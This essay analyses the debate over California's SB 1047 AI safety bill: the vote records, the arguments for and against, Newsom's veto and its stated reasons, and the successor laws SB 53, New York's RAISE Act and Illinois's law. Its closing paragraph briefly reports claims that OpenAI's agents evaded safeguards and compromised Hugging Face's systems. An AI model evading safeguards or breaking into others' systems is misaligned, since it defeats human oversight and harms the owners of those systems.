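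Early reports of the Assembly vote disagree. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 to 9, KQED reported 41 to 16, and Senator Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* reported 49 to 15. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), gives 48 to 16 and lists every name. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so the reporters probably took their figures when it reached that number, before everyone had voted. That may also be why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill had "squeaked by", although it passed with seven more votes than it needed.

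Seven of the 16 votes against came from Democrats, and two Republicans voted in favour. One of those Republicans, Devon Mathis, wanted large technology companies to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something". Another 13 members answered the roll call that morning but did not vote on the bill.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had received enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. An override was unlikely anyway, since the legislature had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

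### Should California have waited for Congress?

On 21 August, the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

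Some members of Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to comment on this one. She and seven other Californian Democrats then wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, still objected after the Assembly voted.

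Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI was also supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. Because of that support, the company could no longer object to state regulation of AI in general, though it could answer that labels have little to do with national security.

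A better reply came from four professors, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they agreed that federal rules would be better in a perfect world. But Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had just ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. That made it harder for agencies to act without Congress. OpenAI's preference for a federal law did not settle what California should do in the absence of one.

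The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the point about jurisdiction into a constitutional argument. American courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state, and the firm considered the benefits to California "essentially nil". It also argued that a state cannot regulate conduct outside its borders, so developers could escape the bill by leaving. These two arguments are in tension, because a law that companies can avoid by moving is a smaller burden on the rest of the country. Bengio and colleagues thought that moving would not help, since the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener that the text contained no such condition, a dispute the courts would have had to decide.

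### Should the law regulate development or misuse?

NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, wrote to Newsom with seven other groups, including the R Street Institute and the Bay Area Council. They accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but thought none could fix the bill's main fault: it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They quoted the eight members of Congress, who thought no developer could fairly be asked to police everything its customers do. On this view, the law should punish the person who uses a model to build a weapon.

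Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the bill would add little, because making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks are already federal crimes. But a criminal penalty does nothing for the victims of an attack, and it may not deter someone who is willing to kill thousands of people. The bill was meant to work earlier, while a developer can still test the model and add safeguards. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to have complete control over users.

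People also disagreed about how new that duty was. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus (2024) argued that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. They thought the bill would mostly have clarified what a developer must do to meet that standard, while giving the state more power to enforce it.

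Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that contracts between software companies and their customers often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That fairly describes ordinary software disputes, but it is much less relevant to a mass-casualty attack, where the victims have usually signed no contract with the developer and have lost more than money.

NetChoice and its allies also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. They cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so do not threaten humanity's existence. That conclusion was irrelevant to much of the bill, which also covered people using a model to make weapons or attack infrastructure, because a model can give someone instructions without learning anything by itself.

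Bengio and colleagues replied that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company would still have had reason to object, because it would have had to pay for tests and audits whether or not the danger was real. The professors argued more convincingly that the risks were uncertain but serious enough to justify precautions, and that some could arrive within years.

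The coalition had a good practical objection to the $100 million threshold. Large customers negotiate discounts on cloud computing, so an "average market price" is hard to establish. For a model near the threshold, the choice of price could determine whether the bill applied.

### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, devoted much of its 2 August letter to start-ups. Amendments two weeks later made some of its complaints out of date. The firm had objected, for example, that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves, making the certificates useless. The amendments removed the perjury penalty. They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which addressed the complaint that a start-up could fall under the bill for cheaply adapting someone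 else's model.

The firm's main argument was that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups for long. Many had already raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied only to the cost of the computing used to train one model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and run its products.

Andreessen Horowitz also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. But the three it named (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) were new models rather than fine-tuned ones, so the 10^26 threshold applied to them.

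The firm described a real trend, citing an estimate that the computing used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly the figure for the largest Llama 3 model, would reach 10^26 in about nine months. But that developer would probably be a very large company. The firm also cited Moore's Law, under which computing gets steadily cheaper, to argue that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. Cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect because of the bill's cost condition.

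The objection about open models was harder to dismiss. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. Most academics could not afford to train a covered model, so the bill would not have regulated them directly. But many of them work with models that large companies publish, and a company might stop publishing its models if it could be held responsible for what other people did with altered copies.

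Wiener's amendments reduced this problem, and Kohler and Klaus reported that the bill's supporters considered it largely solved. But a company that released its weights would still have had to plan for someone removing the safeguards, whereas a company that kept its weights private could monitor its users and cut them off.

Opponents also warned that developers would leave the state. Andreessen Horowitz listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, and noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union. Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd that large companies would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety testing.

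Mowshowitz looked for an answer in share prices. On 17 September, after Newsom spoke of the bill's possible "chilling effect", its chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. The share prices of the big AI companies did not move noticeably in response, either that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill to cripple AI development, shares in the chip maker Nvidia should have risen. This is decent evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weak evidence about the effect on start-ups, whose shares are not publicly traded.

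### The case that the bill was a bare minimum

Bengio and colleagues thought the bill demanded remarkably little. It had no licensing system, and developers did not need the state's permission to train or release a model. Companies would assess their own risks and would not be automatically liable for a catastrophe. The professors complained that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. The large developers had already voluntarily committed to many of the bill's measures, and the professors also saw it as a way to hold them to those commitments.

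They somewhat understated the burden, because the bill also required outside audits. Hinton described the bill differently, calling for "legislation with real teeth" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Wiener's office. Both descriptions fit the bill, which left most of the details to the developer but carried fines that could reach tens of millions of dollars.

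Some people in the industry also supported the bill. On 26 August Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should "probably" pass it. He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, which their employers opposed. They were a small part of the industry's workforce.

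### The veto message

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline. He accepted much of the supporters' case, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

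His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. Regulating only the large ones, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security". His premise is plausible, because developers can use a large model to train a smaller one that keeps many of its abilities, a technique called distillation. Models below any fixed threshold may therefore also develop dangerous abilities.

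The bill's omission of small models does not easily justify the veto. If small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to add rules for them, and the veto left large models without the bill's rules. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, doubted that anyone in California believed this was Newsom's real reason. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had been worrying about a chilling effect only weeks earlier, and that a lower threshold would have made it worse. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although his veto message had criticised the bill for leaving small models out.

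Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. A small model that helped run an electrical grid would have been exempt, while a large one that answered customer complaints would have faced "stringent standards".

Use-based rules are a reasonable way to regulate errors, because a mistake matters more in a power station than in a complaints department. They work less well against deliberate misuse, because the same large model can answer complaints for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack. Mowshowitz argued that once a general-purpose model is available, a list of forbidden uses will not stop a terrorist, especially if the weights are public. He also expected use-based rules to burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have, since every company that deployed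 AI might have to comply. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, shared his worry about the burden on businesses.

Newsom wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He did not explain what evidence would have been enough. The bill would have produced some evidence, because it required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and keep the results.

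Piper blamed lobbyists for the veto, and Mowshowitz suspected lobbying, concern for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. They inferred these motives largely from the weakness of Newsom's stated reasons, which is only indirect evidence. Ball believed Newsom at least meant what he wrote about wanting to regulate AI later.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "responsible guardrails": Li, who had opposed the bill; Tino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risks.

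### Clark's post and other replies

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. He complained that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called it "disgraceful" that many opponents had spread misinformation. He took some comfort from the debate because he thought it had made developers more aware that they already had to exercise reasonable care or risk being sued.

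Clark was more diplomatic. In the post that Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that the final bill "was not perfect" but was "a promising first step" towards reducing severe risks. The bill's core was that developers should write meaningful safety policies and that someone should be able to check whether they follow them. Anthropic considered this a prerequisite for a large and thriving AI industry. Clark called it "welcome news" that Newsom also wanted people to work out the right rules together, and promised that Anthropic would look for a consensus the following year.

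Campaigners for the bill listed the post, alongside posts by the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, as an example for disappointed supporters to share. It was a slightly odd choice, because Clark did not criticise Newsom or express disappointment. But he was warmer about the bill than in August, when he had insisted that Anthropic's letter was not an endorsement. By the end of September, praising the bill no longer committed Anthropic to anything. Mowshowitz thought Clark was right, given his position, to treat Newsom's reasons as sincere, and added, "I'm not Jack Clark."

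### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, the bill enacted recommendations from the expert group Newsom had convened. It kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and dropped most of SB 1047's contentious provisions.

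| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Reasonable care and ban on unsafe release | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
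| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection | Protection mainly for staff who work on serious safety risks |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

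Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 applies almost unchanged to SB 53. The new law also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether their use is high-risk, and excludes small ones. He signed it anyway, which suggests that the size threshold was not decisive in 2024 and that the burden on developers mattered more. A defender of Newsom could answer that a law is less likely to create a false sense of security when it provides only for transparency.

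Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law gave the company several things it had requested without success in 2024, including 15 days to report most incidents and no requirement to check customers. It left out Anthropic's proposal that a developer with a poor safety plan should share liability for a catastrophe. Without that provision, the law does little to penalise a weak plan, although an injured person could still sue under ordinary tort law.

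New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The New York law requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law.

Opponents of state regulation have meanwhile sought federal action. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike the laws down.

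The sponsors of the three state laws have since asked for more than any of them managed to pass. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, which Senator Wiener's office published in 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under an agreement that outsiders could verify. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 does not give California the power to impose such a slowdown.
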